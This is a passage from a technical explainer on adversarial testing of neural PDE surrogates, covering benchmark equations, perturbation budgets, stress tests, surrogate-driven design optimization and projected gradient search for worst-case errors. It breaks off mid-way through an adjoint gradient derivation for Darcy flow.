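# Adversarial Search for the Worst Errors of Neural PDE Surrogates

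## Neural PDE surrogates, their inputs and their average error

A partial differential equation (PDE) relates an unknown function of several variables, such as the velocity of a fluid at every point and moment, to its own rates of change in space and time. Scientists and engineers use PDEs to describe flow, heat, stress and electric potential. Few of the PDEs they work with have a known formula for the solution, so they compute approximate solutions with numerical solvers, which are slow. A neural PDE surrogate is a neural network trained to imitate a solver. It takes the same input and returns nearly the same solution in a small fraction of the time. Developers usually report a surrogate's average error over a few hundred test cases, whereas an adversarial search looks for the inputs on which the surrogate and solver disagree most.

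Besides the equation, the solution of a PDE depends on the initial condition (the state at time zero), the boundary condition (what happens at the edge of the domain), the coefficients (material properties such as viscosity or permeability) and the shape of the domain. A surrogate can take any of these as input, and an adversary can change whichever ones it takes.

### Three benchmark equations

Three equations recur in this literature, largely because *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (Li, Kovachki and colleagues, 2020) tested its surrogate on them. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness for Fourier Neural Operators* (Adesoji and Chen, 2022) then used the same three in the first adversarial study of that surrogate.

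Burgers' equation is a one-dimensional model of a viscous fluid:

∂u/∂t + ∂(u²/2)/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x²

Here u(x, t) is the velocity and ν the viscosity. The second term on the left lets fast fluid catch up with slow fluid, which steepens the profile, and the term on the right smooths it out. Li and colleagues solve the equation on the interval from 0 to 1 with a periodic boundary (whatever leaves on the right re-enters on the left) and ν = 0.1. The input is the initial condition, a single curve, and the output is the velocity at t = 1.

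Darcy flow describes steady seepage through a porous material:

−∇·(a(x) ∇u(x)) = f(x), with u = 0 on the edge of a unit square

The unknown u is the pressure, f is a source, and the coefficient a measures how easily fluid passes at each point. The problem does not involve time, so the input is the coefficient field rather than an initial condition. In the benchmark data, f equals 1 everywhere and a takes only two values, 12 and 3, in random patches. Although the equation is linear in u, the map from a to u is nonlinear, because doubling a halves u.

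The third benchmark is the two-dimensional Navier–Stokes equation for an incompressible fluid, in terms of the vorticity w (the local spin of the flow):

∂w/∂t + u·∇w = ν Δw + f, with ∇·u = 0

The domain is a square with periodic boundaries. The surrogate receives the vorticity over the first ten units of time and predicts it at later times. Li and colleagues use viscosities of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵, and shorten the forecast as the viscosity falls because the flow becomes chaotic. The shape of the domain is fixed in each of the three benchmarks, but it varies in problems such as airfoil design.

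### What a solver does, and what it costs

A solver represents the continuous function by its values on a grid. It approximates derivatives by arithmetic on neighbouring values (finite differences) or on the function's component frequencies (spectral methods). If the equation involves time, the solver advances the grid values in small time steps. Finer grids give more accurate answers but take longer to compute. For their Navier–Stokes data, Li and colleagues used a grid of 256 × 256 points and a time step of 0.0001, or 10,000 steps per unit of time.

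One such run is practical, but some tasks require thousands. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, inferring the initial vorticity from sparse, noisy measurements at time 50 took 30,000 runs. The solver, at the largest time step that kept it stable, needed 2.2 seconds per run, or over 18 hours in all. The surrogate needed 0.005 seconds per run, or two and a half minutes in all. Generating its training data and training it had taken 12 hours, so it saved time even on the first problem of this kind.

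G denotes the solver, F the surrogate and a the input, whatever its type. By convention, G(a) counts as the correct solution, although a solver on a finite grid also has some error.

### Three kinds of surrogate

A neural operator is a surrogate that maps a whole input function to a whole solution function. The Fourier neural operator (FNO) of Li and colleagues takes the input's values on a regular grid. A small network first expands the value at each grid point into a longer vector v, with 64 entries for Burgers and 32 for the two-dimensional problems. Four Fourier layers follow, and each replaces v by

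σ( W v + FFT⁻¹( R · FFT(v) ) )

The fast Fourier transform (FFT) splits v into waves of different frequencies. The layer keeps only the lowest frequencies (16 in one dimension and 12 per direction in two), multiplies them by trained weights R, and transforms back. W is a second set of weights that acts at each grid point separately, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. A final small network turns the result into the solution. Each wave spans the whole domain, so a single layer can link distant points. The review *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* (2025) gives this as one reason to work with frequencies; another is that low frequencies carry the coarse features of a solution and high ones the fine features.

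Dropping frequencies inside the layer still leaves fine detail in the surrogate as a whole, because high frequencies pass through W and σ creates new ones. For Navier–Stokes at ν = 10⁻³, Li and colleagues got errors of 1% or less with 12 frequencies, although cutting the true solution off at 20 frequencies already gives an error of about 2%. A perturbation too fine for R can therefore still change the output.

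The deep operator network, which Lu, Jin and Karniadakis introduced in *DeepONet* (2019), splits the work between two networks. The branch network takes the input function's values at m fixed points, the sensors ξ₁ to ξₘ, and returns p numbers. The trunk network takes the coordinates y of one query point and also returns p numbers. In the notation of *Solving forward and inverse PDE problems on unknown manifolds* (2024), the prediction at y multiplies them in pairs and adds a constant:

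F(a)(y) = Σₖ bₖ(a(ξ₁), …, a(ξₘ)) · tₖ(y) + b₀

*AI Meets Plasticity* (2026), a survey, describes the branch outputs as learned coefficients and the trunk outputs as learned basis values. Training therefore fixes p shapes, and the input, however unusual, only sets how much of each goes into the predicted solution.

*Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)* (Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis, 2017) introduced the physics-informed neural network (PINN). The network takes a time and a position and returns u there, so it is itself the solution of one particular problem. Training needs no solver. The loss adds the squared mismatch with the initial and boundary data to the squared PDE residual at "collocation points" scattered over the domain. The residual is what remains when the network's output is substituted into the equation. For a Burgers problem with initial condition −sin(πx) and ν = 0.01/π,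 100 data points and 10,000 collocation points gave an error of 0.067% after about a minute of training. With the same 100 data points, 2,000 collocation points gave 6.6% and 4,000 gave 27%, so adding collocation points does not always reduce the error.

Each new initial condition requires training a new PINN. Some versions accept a physical parameter, such as the viscosity, as an extra input, so that one network covers a range of values. *Artificial intelligence for partial differential equations in computational mechanics* (2024) notes that a DeepONet whose branch network stays fixed reduces to a PINN. A plain PINN has no input function to perturb, so the search can only look for the place and time at which its error is largest, or also the parameter value if the network accepts one.

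### Relative error, and what its average hides

The usual measure of accuracy for one input is the relative error,

‖F(a) − G(a)‖ / ‖G(a)‖

where the norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over all grid points. If the solver gives 3 and 4 at two points and the surrogate gives 3 and 4.1, the difference has norm 0.1, the reference has norm 5, and the relative error is 2%. The reference here is the solver's solution for the same input. The published test error is the mean of this quantity over fresh inputs from the distribution that also produced the training data. Li and colleagues, with 200 test inputs as their default, report these averages for the FNO (the ranges cover different grids or variants of the network):

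| Equation | Input | Output | Average relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, ν = 0.1 | initial velocity | velocity at t = 1 | 1.4–1.6% |
| Darcy | coefficient field | pressure | 1.0–1.1% |
| Navier–Stokes, ν = 10⁻³, 1,000 training examples | vorticity up to t = 10 | vorticity up to t = 50 | 0.9–1.3% |
| Navier–Stokes, ν = 10⁻⁴, 1,000 training examples | same | vorticity up to t = 30 | 16–19% |
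| Navier–Stokes, ν = 10⁻⁴, 10,000 training examples | same | vorticity up to t = 30 | about 8% |
| Navier–Stokes, ν = 10⁻⁵, 1,000 training examples | same | vorticity up to t = 20 | 16–19% |

Errors of 1 or 2% are common on the easier problems. *From Theory to Application* (2025) compared three neural operators, including the FNO and DeepONet, on a Poisson problem, and all three had mean errors below 1.5%.

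Now suppose a surrogate is off by 1% on 199 of 200 test inputs and by 100% on the last one. Its average error is (199 × 1% + 100%) / 200, or about 1.5%, which would look respectable in the table above. A test set may also miss such bad inputs entirely. If they make up one in 10,000 of the distribution, a test set of 200 will contain none of them about 98% of the time.

The norm also averages the error over the grid. Suppose the solution equals 1 at every point of a 64 × 64 grid, and a surrogate is exactly right at 4,095 points but returns 0 at the remaining one. The relative error is 1/64, again about 1.6%. An engineer who needs the peak stress in a part may care only about that one point.

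Some inputs practically never occur in the test distribution. The Burgers initial conditions are smooth random curves, and under Li and colleagues' formula a ripple with ten periods has a standard deviation about sixty times smaller than one with a single period. The Darcy coefficient is always 3 or 12, so no test sample will contain a field with the value 3.1 anywhere. The average error does not directly measure how the surrogate performs on such a field.

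A surrogate with a lower average error is not necessarily more robust. In *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families*, Shikhman (2026) tested 750 trained models, with 50 FNOs, 50 DeepONet-style models and 50 convolutional neural operators for each of five equations. He measured how much the error grew under changes such as parameters beyond the training range, unfamiliar boundary conditions, other grid resolutions, longer forecasts and small input perturbations. The FNO had the lowest ordinary error on all five equations. On the Poisson equation, it was also the least robust to perturbations and changes of resolution, while the convolutional model had the worst ordinary error but stayed stable. The robustness scores call for some caution, because the main score divides the worst error under stress by the ordinary error, so a very accurate model can score badly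 even when its stressed error is modest.

Shikhman's "worst" is the worst result on a fixed list of prepared tests. The true worst-case error is the largest error over all allowed inputs. A finite sample gives only a lower bound on this error, and getting closer to it requires optimization.

### Adversarial examples, and a correct answer that moves

The idea of optimizing an input for error comes from image classification. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) computed barely visible changes that made a network misclassify every correctly classified image they tried. Random noise was far less effective. Handwritten digits under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them were still classified correctly 51% of the time, while computed changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed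 a simple explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If an input has n entries and a linear model's weights have average magnitude m, then shifting every entry by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by εmn, which grows with n even though no entry changes by more than ε. A classifier that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error under such a change, with ε at a quarter of the pixel range. Theoretical work on the phenomenon continues, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). Surrogate inputs can also have many entries. For example, ten frames of vorticity on a 64 × 64 grid contain 40,960 numbers.

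The search method depends on how much access the searcher has to the surrogate. In a white-box search, the searcher has the network's weights and can use backpropagation to compute the derivative of the error with respect to every input entry at once. Adesoji and Chen assume this access. In a black-box search, the searcher can only submit inputs and observe outputs, and has to find the directions that increase the error by trial. Sun (2026), in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, points out that ordinary white-box access covers only the surrogate's derivative. The PDE solver's derivative is extra information that many solvers do not supply.

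Szegedy and colleagues could assume that a small perturbation "cannot change the object category" of an image, so a network that changes its answer has made a mistake. The correct solution of a PDE, however, generally does change with the input. For example, multiplying the Darcy coefficient by 1.05 everywhere lowers the exact pressure from u to u/1.05, a drop of about 4.8%. A surrogate whose output drops by 4.8% has responded correctly, while one whose output doesn't change is now wrong by 5%. A stability test carried over unchanged from image classification would rate the second surrogate as better.

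How much the true solution changes when the input is perturbed depends on the equation and the perturbation. In the Burgers benchmark, viscosity alone would shrink a ripple with ten periods by a factor of about e³⁹⁵ before t = 1, so nearly any response of the surrogate to a small ripple of that kind is error. In a chaotic Navier–Stokes flow, a tiny change in the input can grow until the true solution looks quite different, so a surrogate that barely reacts is suspect. For robustness, Sun therefore requires the difference F(a) − G(a) to stay small as the input changes, however much F(a) itself changes.

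## Which inputs are perturbed, and by how much

An adversarial search needs a limit on its inputs. Without one, it could multiply the initial velocity by a thousand and find an enormous error of no use to an engineer. The perturbed input must still describe a problem of the intended kind (a permeability has to stay positive, for example), and it must stay close to an ordinary input. The allowed distance is called the perturbation budget. A sensible budget depends on whether the input is an initial field, a boundary value, a coefficient field, a single parameter or a shape.

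### Initial fields and source terms

The surrogate receives an initial condition or source term as a list of values, taken at grid points for an FNO or at sensors for a DeepONet. A perturbation δ adds a number δⱼ to the j-th value. The simplest limit on the size of δ is |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every j. Under this limit, neighbouring values can change in the same direction or in opposite directions, so both smooth and jagged perturbations are allowed.

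Take the Burgers problem in *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (2026), which has ν = 0.1 and a grid of 64 points on the interval from 0 to 2π. The paper perturbs the initial velocity with a Gaussian bump,

δⱼ = m · exp(−(j − c)² / (2 · 5²)), with |m| ≤ 0.3

where c is the grid point at the centre. The bump spans about 20 of the 64 points. A per-point limit of 0.3 admits it, but also admits a zigzag that adds 0.3 and −0.3 at alternate points. By t = 1, viscosity alone would lower the peak of the bump from 0.3 to about 0.22, and would shrink the zigzag by a factor of about e¹⁰². A correct surrogate therefore responds to the bump and ignores the zigzag. (Neither change is small: 0.3 is 30–60% of the typical peak of an initial condition in that paper.)

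The width of this bump depends on the grid. On a 256-point grid, the same formula gives a bump a quarter as wide, and viscosity would lower its peak to about 0.08. Two experiments with the same budget could therefore test different physical changes.

The ordinary Euclidean norm, the square root of Σδⱼ², has a similar defect. Adding 0.01 everywhere is the same physical change on any grid, but its norm is 0.08 on 64 points and 0.32 on 1,024. *StablePDENet* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removes this dependence by dividing the sum by the number of points before taking the root. This scaled sum approximates an integral of δ² over the domain, which does not depend on the grid. Sun likewise defines every budget as the norm of a function and treats the computed vector norm as an approximation to it. A given physical change then uses nearly the same share of the budget on coarse and fine grids.

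A grid-independent norm doesn't by itself make perturbations smooth. A spike of height h at one of n points has a normalised norm of h/√n, so a budget of 0.1 allows a spike of 0.8 on 64 points and 3.2 on 1,024. The per-point limit avoids tall spikes, but each refinement of the grid lets in a faster zigzag. To exclude both, Huang and colleagues build some of their perturbations from a fixed set of modes φₙ, such as the lowest frequencies:

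δ = Σₙ βₙφₙ, with ‖β‖ ≤ ε‖c‖

Here β lists the coefficients of the perturbation and c lists those of the input. If the modes are orthonormal, ε = 0.05 allows a perturbation whose norm is up to 5% of the input's. Huang and colleagues also use a per-point limit, which they describe as a conservative stress test rather than a model of smooth measurement noise.

A Sobolev norm is a less abrupt alternative, because it penalizes high frequencies without forbidding them. In its simplest version, it multiplies the contribution of a ripple with k periods by √(1 + k²). A 32-period ripple then uses about 23 times as much of the budget as a one-period ripple of the same height.

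The norm also determines what the worst perturbation looks like. Suppose an input has three entries, and the error changes at rates 3, −4 and 0.1 as each one increases. Sun defines the steepest direction as the one with the largest gain for a given norm. With a per-point limit of 1, it is (1, −1, 1), which moves the third entry by the full limit even though that entry barely affects the error. With a Euclidean limit of 1, it is about (0.6, −0.8, 0.02). If the absolute changes can add up to at most 1, it is (0, −1, 0), which changes only the second entry. Per-point limits therefore tend to produce dense perturbations, such as the zigzag.

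A sparse budget limits how many entries may change. It also needs a range for the new values, since a single entry could otherwise grow without bound. The search must also choose which entries to change, and there are 41,664 ways to choose three of 64. On a grid, a fixed number of entries covers less of the domain as the grid becomes finer. Limiting the count makes more sense when each entry is a separate physical quantity or sensor, as in the heat-exchanger study described later.

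Even two smooth perturbations with equal energy can do unequal damage. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition*, derive this exactly for the Poisson equation, −Δu = f, where the input is the source f. The solver divides each mode of f by its eigenvalue λ, and their surrogate multiplies it by a learned factor h(λ). The squared error, measured in the gradient of u, is then

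Σᵢ λᵢ (1/λᵢ − h(λᵢ))² |fᵢ|²

where fᵢ is the strength of mode i in the source. On a circle of circumference 2π, a mode with k periods has λ = k². Suppose h is 1% off at k = 1 and zero for every k above 12. A source of unit strength causes an error of 0.01 if it has one period and 0.077 if it has 13. At 100 periods the error is back to 0.01, because the true solution hardly contains that frequency. If h instead stays constant beyond k = 12, the error at 100 periods is 0.68. The most damaging frequency therefore depends on the individual surrogate, which is a good reason to search for it. The formula holds only for surrogates that treat each mode separately, whereas an FNO or DeepONet mixes them.

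### Boundary values

A DeepONet can take boundary values as its branch input. The three benchmark problems have no boundary input to perturb, because two have periodic boundaries and the Darcy problem always sets u = 0 on the boundary.

For steady diffusion problems with prescribed edge values, a per-point limit on the perturbation also bounds the change in the exact solution. By the maximum principle, if no edge value changes by more than ε, the solution changes by no more than ε anywhere. Few other perturbations have such a convenient bound. If a surrogate's output changes by more than ε at any point, the surrogate must be wrong on the original input, the perturbed input, or both, and this can be detected without running a solver.

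Fine ripples matter less in the boundary values because they fade quickly away from the edge. In the simplest case, with a constant coefficient and a straight edge, a ripple shrinks to about 0.2% of its height within one wavelength. A search for errors deep inside the domain should therefore concentrate on long waves. In a time-dependent problem, the boundary values must also match the initial condition where the two meet, or the search creates a jump that the original problem didn't have.

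Some boundary changes cannot be made small. For instance, there is no obvious halfway point between prescribing a wall's temperature and prescribing the heat flux through it, so a tester has to list such alternatives in advance.

### Coefficient fields and cell flips

A continuous coefficient field, such as a smoothly varying permeability, allows the same budgets as an initial field, as long as the coefficient stays positive. A relative limit usually suits it better than an absolute one. Adding 1 to a Darcy coefficient lowers the exact pressure by 25% if the coefficient is 3 everywhere, but by only 8% if it is 12 everywhere.

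Every cell in the benchmark Darcy field contains either 3 or 12, so a search that keeps the field two-valued can only flip cells from one value to the other. Each flip changes a cell's value by 9, so a per-point limit below 9 rules out every flip, and it is more natural to limit the number of flips. Five flips alter 0.12% of the area on a 64 × 64 grid but 0.03% on a 128 × 128 grid, so a limit is easier to compare between grids if it is set as a share of the area rather than a number of flips.

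The effect of a flip depends heavily on where it happens. If ten cells with coefficient 12 lie one behind another, with a fixed pressure difference across the row, flipping one cell to 3 cuts the flow by 23%. If the cells lie side by side, fluid can still pass through the other nine, and the same flip cuts the flow by 7.5%. The exact solution changes substantially in both cases, so the relevant measure is the re-solved error, which compares the surrogate with the solver when both receive the flipped field.

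There are about 10¹⁶ ways to choose five cells out of 4,096, too many to try. A white-box search can instead rank the cells by gradient, multiplying each cell's derivative by +9 or −9 to estimate the effect of a flip. The estimate can be poor because a flip is a large step. For example, a cell's resistance to flow is 1/a. For a flip from 12 to 3, the derivative predicts that resistance will increase by 0.0625, but the actual increase is 0.25. For a flip from 3 to 12, it predicts a decrease of 1, but the actual decrease is 0.25. This biases the ranking towards flips from 3 to 12, so the search should evaluate its top candidates before accepting them.

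Isolated flips also produce speckle, while the training fields consist of patches. Allowing flips only along the edges of existing patches would keep the field closer to the training distribution but would weaken the search.

### Scalar parameters

Viscosity, or the volatility in a financial model, is a single number, so the natural budget is an interval around its usual value. It is often best to express this interval as a percentage or a ratio, since viscosities of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵ may both be of interest.

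Shikhman supplies known scalar parameters to the surrogate as an extra input channel, next to the fields, so one viscosity on a 64 × 64 grid becomes 4,096 equal numbers. The search has to change all of them by the same amount. If it perturbs them separately, the input describes a fluid whose viscosity varies from point to point, and a solver for constant viscosity can't compute the matching solution. The search shouldn't change channels that hold the coordinates of the grid points at all.

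With one or two parameters, trying a fine grid of values is often good enough, and an elaborate search brings little.

### Preset stress tests

Shikhman's study extends this fixed-list approach to every type of input except shape. It covers the Poisson and Navier–Stokes equations, the nonlinear Schrödinger equation for waves, the Black–Scholes equation for option prices and the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. Not every stress applies to every equation, but for a given equation the study tests all three architectures on the same list, without retraining them on the new conditions.

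The table lists degradation factors (worst error under a stress divided by ordinary error), each averaged over 50 models. CNO stands for convolutional neural operator.

| Equation and stress | FNO | DeepONet-style | CNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, coefficient scale | 1.99 | 1.27 | 1.09 |
| Poisson, boundary condition | 1.50 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Poisson, grid resolution | 18.4 | 1.88 | 1.05 |
| Poisson, input perturbation | 11.2 | 1.55 | 1.06 |
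| Schrödinger, strength of nonlinearity | 3.87 | 2.23 | 2.62 |
| Navier–Stokes, viscosity | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Navier–Stokes, input perturbation | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Navier–Stokes, longer forecast | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.14 |
| Black–Scholes, type of payoff | 6.31 | 2.34 | 12.2 |

The resolution result for the FNO on Poisson is especially clear evidence of a defect. A finer grid describes the same physical problem, so the correct solution hardly changes, yet the error grew about 18-fold (95% confidence interval 16.9 to 20.0). The payoff result for the CNO varies more across the 50 models, with a standard deviation of 7.8.

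Preset tests make architectures easy to compare and correspond to changes that a user can name, but they are a weak guide to the worst case when the input has thousands of entries. To first order, a random perturbation of n entries raises the error by roughly 1/√n as much as the best perturbation of equal Euclidean norm, or 1/64 as much for 4,096 entries. The FNO's factor of 1.02 for perturbed Navier–Stokes inputs therefore doesn't rule out much larger errors. With an optimized perturbation, Sun raised the difference between surrogate and solver on one Navier–Stokes input from 34.82 to 263.9, a factor of about 7.6. The two factors aren't directly comparable, because they come from different networks and budgets, and Sun's is for a single displayed input.

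Some of Shikhman's factors are below 1. For example, input perturbation reduced the FNO's error on Black–Scholes to 0.91 times its ordinary value. A search that starts from the unperturbed input and keeps the worst candidate can't end with a smaller error than it started with.

### Shapes

A surrogate can take a shape as a few design parameters, the control points of a smooth curve, a list of surface points, or a grid that marks which cells are solid. With a grid, changing the shape means flipping cells, as in the Darcy problem.

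*Deep Neural Operators Can Serve as Accurate Surrogates for Shape Optimization* (Shukla, Oommen and colleagues, 2023) presents two versions of a DeepONet airfoil surrogate that differ in how their inputs describe the shape. The airfoils belong to the NACA four-digit family, a set of wing sections defined by explicit formulas. Their thickness is fixed at 15% of the chord (the length from front to back). The camber m, which measures how strongly the section curves, ranges from 0 to 9% of the chord, and the position p of the highest camber lies between 20% and 50% of the way back. One version takes only m and p as its shape inputs, while the other takes 30 control points of a spline fitted to the surface.

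Perturbations of the same distance can again produce very different shapes. For p = 0.4, raising m by 0.001 moves the centre line of the airfoil by at most 0.1% of the chord and tilts it by at most 0.3 degrees. With 100 surface points along each side of the original airfoil, moving neighbouring points alternately up and down by the same 0.1% tilts the surface back and forth by about 7 degrees near the middle. Under a limit on distance alone, a slightly more curved airfoil and a corrugated one count as equally close to the original. Limits on slope or curvature distinguish the two, and a search restricted to smooth design parameters excludes the corrugated one.

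Control points are an intermediate case. All the training airfoils are generated from two parameters, so they lie on a two-dimensional surface in the space of 30 control-point inputs. A search that varies the inputs freely would leave that surface almost immediately. It would probably find large errors, but mostly on shapes the network wasn't trained for.

Direct adversarial searches over shape parameters appear to be rare. Adesoji and Chen, Huang and colleagues, and Sun all perturb fields or coefficients on a fixed domain. A related experiment, discussed in the section on physics-informed networks, moves surface points on an airfoil. Shape perturbations are harder to check because each new shape needs a new mesh before the solver can run, and a white-box search that uses the solver's derivative must also account for the moving mesh.

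### Design optimization as an accidental search

Engineers routinely search over shapes for a different purpose. They use an optimizer to find the shape with the lowest drag or the highest lift-to-drag ratio, and a surrogate reduces the computation each trial needs. The optimizer works only with the predicted drag, which is the true drag plus the surrogate's error. It can lower the prediction by finding a shape with lower drag or one whose drag the surrogate underestimates.

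Suppose 1,000 candidate shapes all have the same true drag, and the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2%. The lowest prediction will be about 6.5% below the true value on average. An optimizer that minimizes predicted drag will choose that shape and appear to have reduced drag by 6.5%, although the true drag is unchanged and the surrogate's average error is under 2%. An adversarial search looks for errors of any kind, whereas an optimizer favours errors that make a design look better than it is. Running the solver once on the chosen design is enough to reveal them.

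Gradient-based optimizers have a further problem, since they follow the slope of the predicted objective. Yao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Derivative-Informed Fourier Neural Operator*, illustrate it with the functions

fₖ(x) = x² + sin(kπx)/k, for x between −1 and 1

The functions f_k approach x² as k grows. At k = 100 the value is off by at most 0.01, but the slope is off by up to π for every k. The true objective x² has one minimum, at 0, while f₁₀₀ has about a hundred local minima spread over the whole interval. An optimizer that starts near x = 0.9 can stop there, at a true value of about 0.8 instead of 0. The lowest of these minima approaches 0 as k grows, so an optimizer that searches globally would do much better.

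Their first proposition turns this into a general bound. Let J be the true objective as a function of the input, computed with the solver G, and let a† be a point where the objective computed with the surrogate F has zero slope. Define the value error E₀ = ‖G(a†) − F(a†)‖ and the derivative error E₁ = ‖DG(a†) − DF(a†)‖, where D denotes the derivative with respect to the input. Then, for smooth enough G, F and objective,

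‖DJ(a†)‖ ≤ C · (‖G(a†)‖ + ‖DG(a†)‖ + ‖a†‖ + 1) · (E₀ + E₁ + E₀E₁)

with a constant C that depends on the objective. The left side is the true slope at the point where the optimizer stopped, and it would be zero at a true optimum. The reason for the bound is fairly simple. By the chain rule, the slope of the objective involves both the solution and its derivative. The surrogate's slope is zero at a†, so whatever true slope remains must come from errors in one or the other.

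A second proposition bounds the distance between the chosen design and the best one. If J is strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount) and a† lies in a region around the true minimum where G and its derivative stay bounded, that distance is at most another constant times E₀ + E₁ + E₀E₁. Many design problems aren't convex, so this result doesn't apply to them.

Both bounds depend on the errors at a†. The average test error is a poor guide to them, because the optimizer chose a† rather than drawing it from the test distribution. The derivative error E₁ is also the size of the derivative of F − G, which Sun uses as one measure of how quickly the outputs of surrogate and solver diverge under perturbation. A surrogate that is fragile in this sense may therefore lead an optimizer to a wrong answer even without an adversary, though the bounds don't show that it will,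 because they are only upper limits. Yao and colleagues address this by training the FNO on the solver's derivatives as well as its solutions, and they report more accurate solutions of inverse problems, especially with few training examples.

The surrogate seems to have worked in the airfoil study. The flow is slow and steady by aeronautical standards, with a Reynolds number of 500, a Mach number of 0.5 and the wing at zero angle to the stream. Shukla and colleagues ran a conventional flow solver on 50 airfoils, then trained the surrogate on 40 and tested it on the other ten. The test errors for pressure, density and the two velocity components were 0.4–0.7%, and the predicted lift-to-drag ratios closely matched the solver's on all 50 shapes. Maximizing this ratio took 15 evaluations and gave p = 0.2 and m = 0.067, a design that Shukla and colleagues judged accurate. One surrogate evaluation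 took about 32,000 times less computation than a solver run.

Their evidence for that last claim is weaker than it looks. A brute-force grid search of 100 designs and a second optimizer found nearly the same shape, but both used the same surrogate and would have shared its errors. The independent check was a solver run on the final shape. Its streamlines agreed well with the predicted ones, apart from some unphysical lines that start at the surface, where the predicted velocity is less accurate, but the paper doesn't give the solver's lift-to-drag ratio. Friction drag depends on how fast the velocity changes at the surface, and two ways of computing this from the surrogate gave lift-to-drag ratios of 0.272 and 0.281 for the same airfoil, a gap of about 3%, which is several times the average field error.

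The optimum also lies at the edge of the trained range, at the smallest allowed p, and the paper infers that a better design exists outside that range. Without the bound, the optimizer would have moved to shapes outside the surrogate's training data. The result is believable because the search had only two parameters, a single smooth peak and firm limits, which left the optimizer little room to exploit the surrogate's errors. It is much weaker support for an unconstrained search over 30 control points.

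A stricter test is to repeat the whole optimization with the solver and compare the resulting designs. Singh, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design* for thermal breaks, which interrupt heat flow through a building's outer shell. They warn that modest errors in a predicted field can grow during optimization and change which design is chosen. Their surrogate, which includes a learned correction estimated from the PDE residual, came closer to the solver's optimized design than an uncorrected surrogate did, with half as many full training simulations. It also cut the optimization time from 178 hours to 18 minutes.

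## Gradient search

A gradient search looks for a surrogate's errors directly, whereas a design optimizer runs into them by accident. At each step, the search computes the gradient of the error and changes all the input entries together in the direction that raises the error fastest.

### The steps of the search

Take as the objective half the squared re-solved error:

E(δ) = ½ ‖F(a + δ) − G(a + δ)‖²

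The search runs as follows.

1. Choose a starting perturbation δ within the budget, either zero or a small random field.
2. Run the surrogate and the solver on a + δ, and subtract their outputs to get the error field e.
3. Compute the gradient g, which lists the derivative of E with respect to every entry of δ.
4. Add a step of size α in the steepest direction, which is sign(g) under a per-point limit (+1 or −1 for each entry) and g/‖g‖ under a Euclidean one.
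5. If δ now exceeds the budget, project it back. Under a per-point limit ε, cut each entry off at ε or −ε. Under a Euclidean limit, shrink the whole perturbation to length ε.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times, and keep the worst input found on the way.
7. Restart from another random δ, and keep the worst input from all the runs.

This is projected gradient descent (PGD). The name says "descent" because raising E is the same as lowering −E.

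The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues used on image classifiers, takes a single full-size step from the original input: δ = ε · sign(g). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* as a one-step attempt at the maximization that PGD carries out in many steps. Suppose the input has one entry, the limit is 1, and the error for positive δ is 1 + δ − δ². The slope at zero is positive, so the sign method jumps to δ = 1, where the error is 1, the same as at the original input. PGD with steps of 0.1 stops at δ = 0.5, where the error is 1.25. The sign method is exact if the error changes linearly across the whole budget, which becomes less plausible as the budget grows.

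PGD finds a local maximum, and another start may lead to a higher one. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters for image classifiers by running PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The perturbations it found were very different, with angles near 90° between them, but their final losses were similar, with no outliers. Isolated higher maxima could still exist where gradient methods rarely find them. PDE surrogates may behave differently. In Sun's Navier–Stokes tests, described below, two versions of the search ended at very different errors.

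A search can use earlier runs to choose new starting points. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) presents a search for the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's answer. The search draws each new starting perturbation at half the size of the smallest successful one found so far.

### Objectives that are flat at the start

The search needs a random start for some objectives but not for others. One that needs it is the prediction change, ½‖F(a + δ) − F(a)‖², which compares the surrogate's outputs with and without the perturbation and doesn't involve the solver. Its minimum is zero, reached at δ = 0, so its gradient there is also zero. As Sun points out, a search that starts from the unperturbed input never moves.

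Starting from a tiny random perturbation δ solves the problem. Let J be the surrogate's Jacobian at a. Near δ = 0, the gradient of the prediction change is approximately JᵀJδ. Suppose the surrogate triples the size of one input pattern and preserves the size of another. Multiplying by JᵀJ then enlarges the first ninefold and leaves the second unchanged. If δ starts with equal amounts of both, and each step replaces δ with the gradient rescaled to the budget, the ratio of the first pattern to the second is 9 to 1 after one step and 729 to 1 after three. The search ends close to the pattern that the surrogate amplifies most, as long as the surrogate is nearly linear over the budget.

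The re-solved error and the fixed-reference error, which compares F(a + δ) with the old solution G(a), rarely have this problem because the surrogate is nearly always slightly wrong at a. This initial error gives the search a slope to follow. Random starts still help the search explore other parts of the budget.

### The solver's share of the gradient

By the chain rule, the gradient of E is

g = DF(a + δ)ᵀ e − DG(a + δ)ᵀ e

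where DF and DG are the Jacobians of the surrogate and the solver. Backpropagation through the network supplies the surrogate's term. The solver's term looks expensive, since DG has about 4.3 billion entries for a 256 × 256 field. But the search needs only the product of its transpose with one vector, e, and an adjoint computation gives this product in a single backward pass.

The Darcy problem shows how this works for a steady equation. On a grid, the equation becomes a linear system A(a)u = b for the pressures u. Differentiating it with respect to the coefficient in cell i gives ∂u/∂aᵢ = −A⁻¹(∂A/∂aᵢ)u. If we solve Aᵀλ = e once for λ, then

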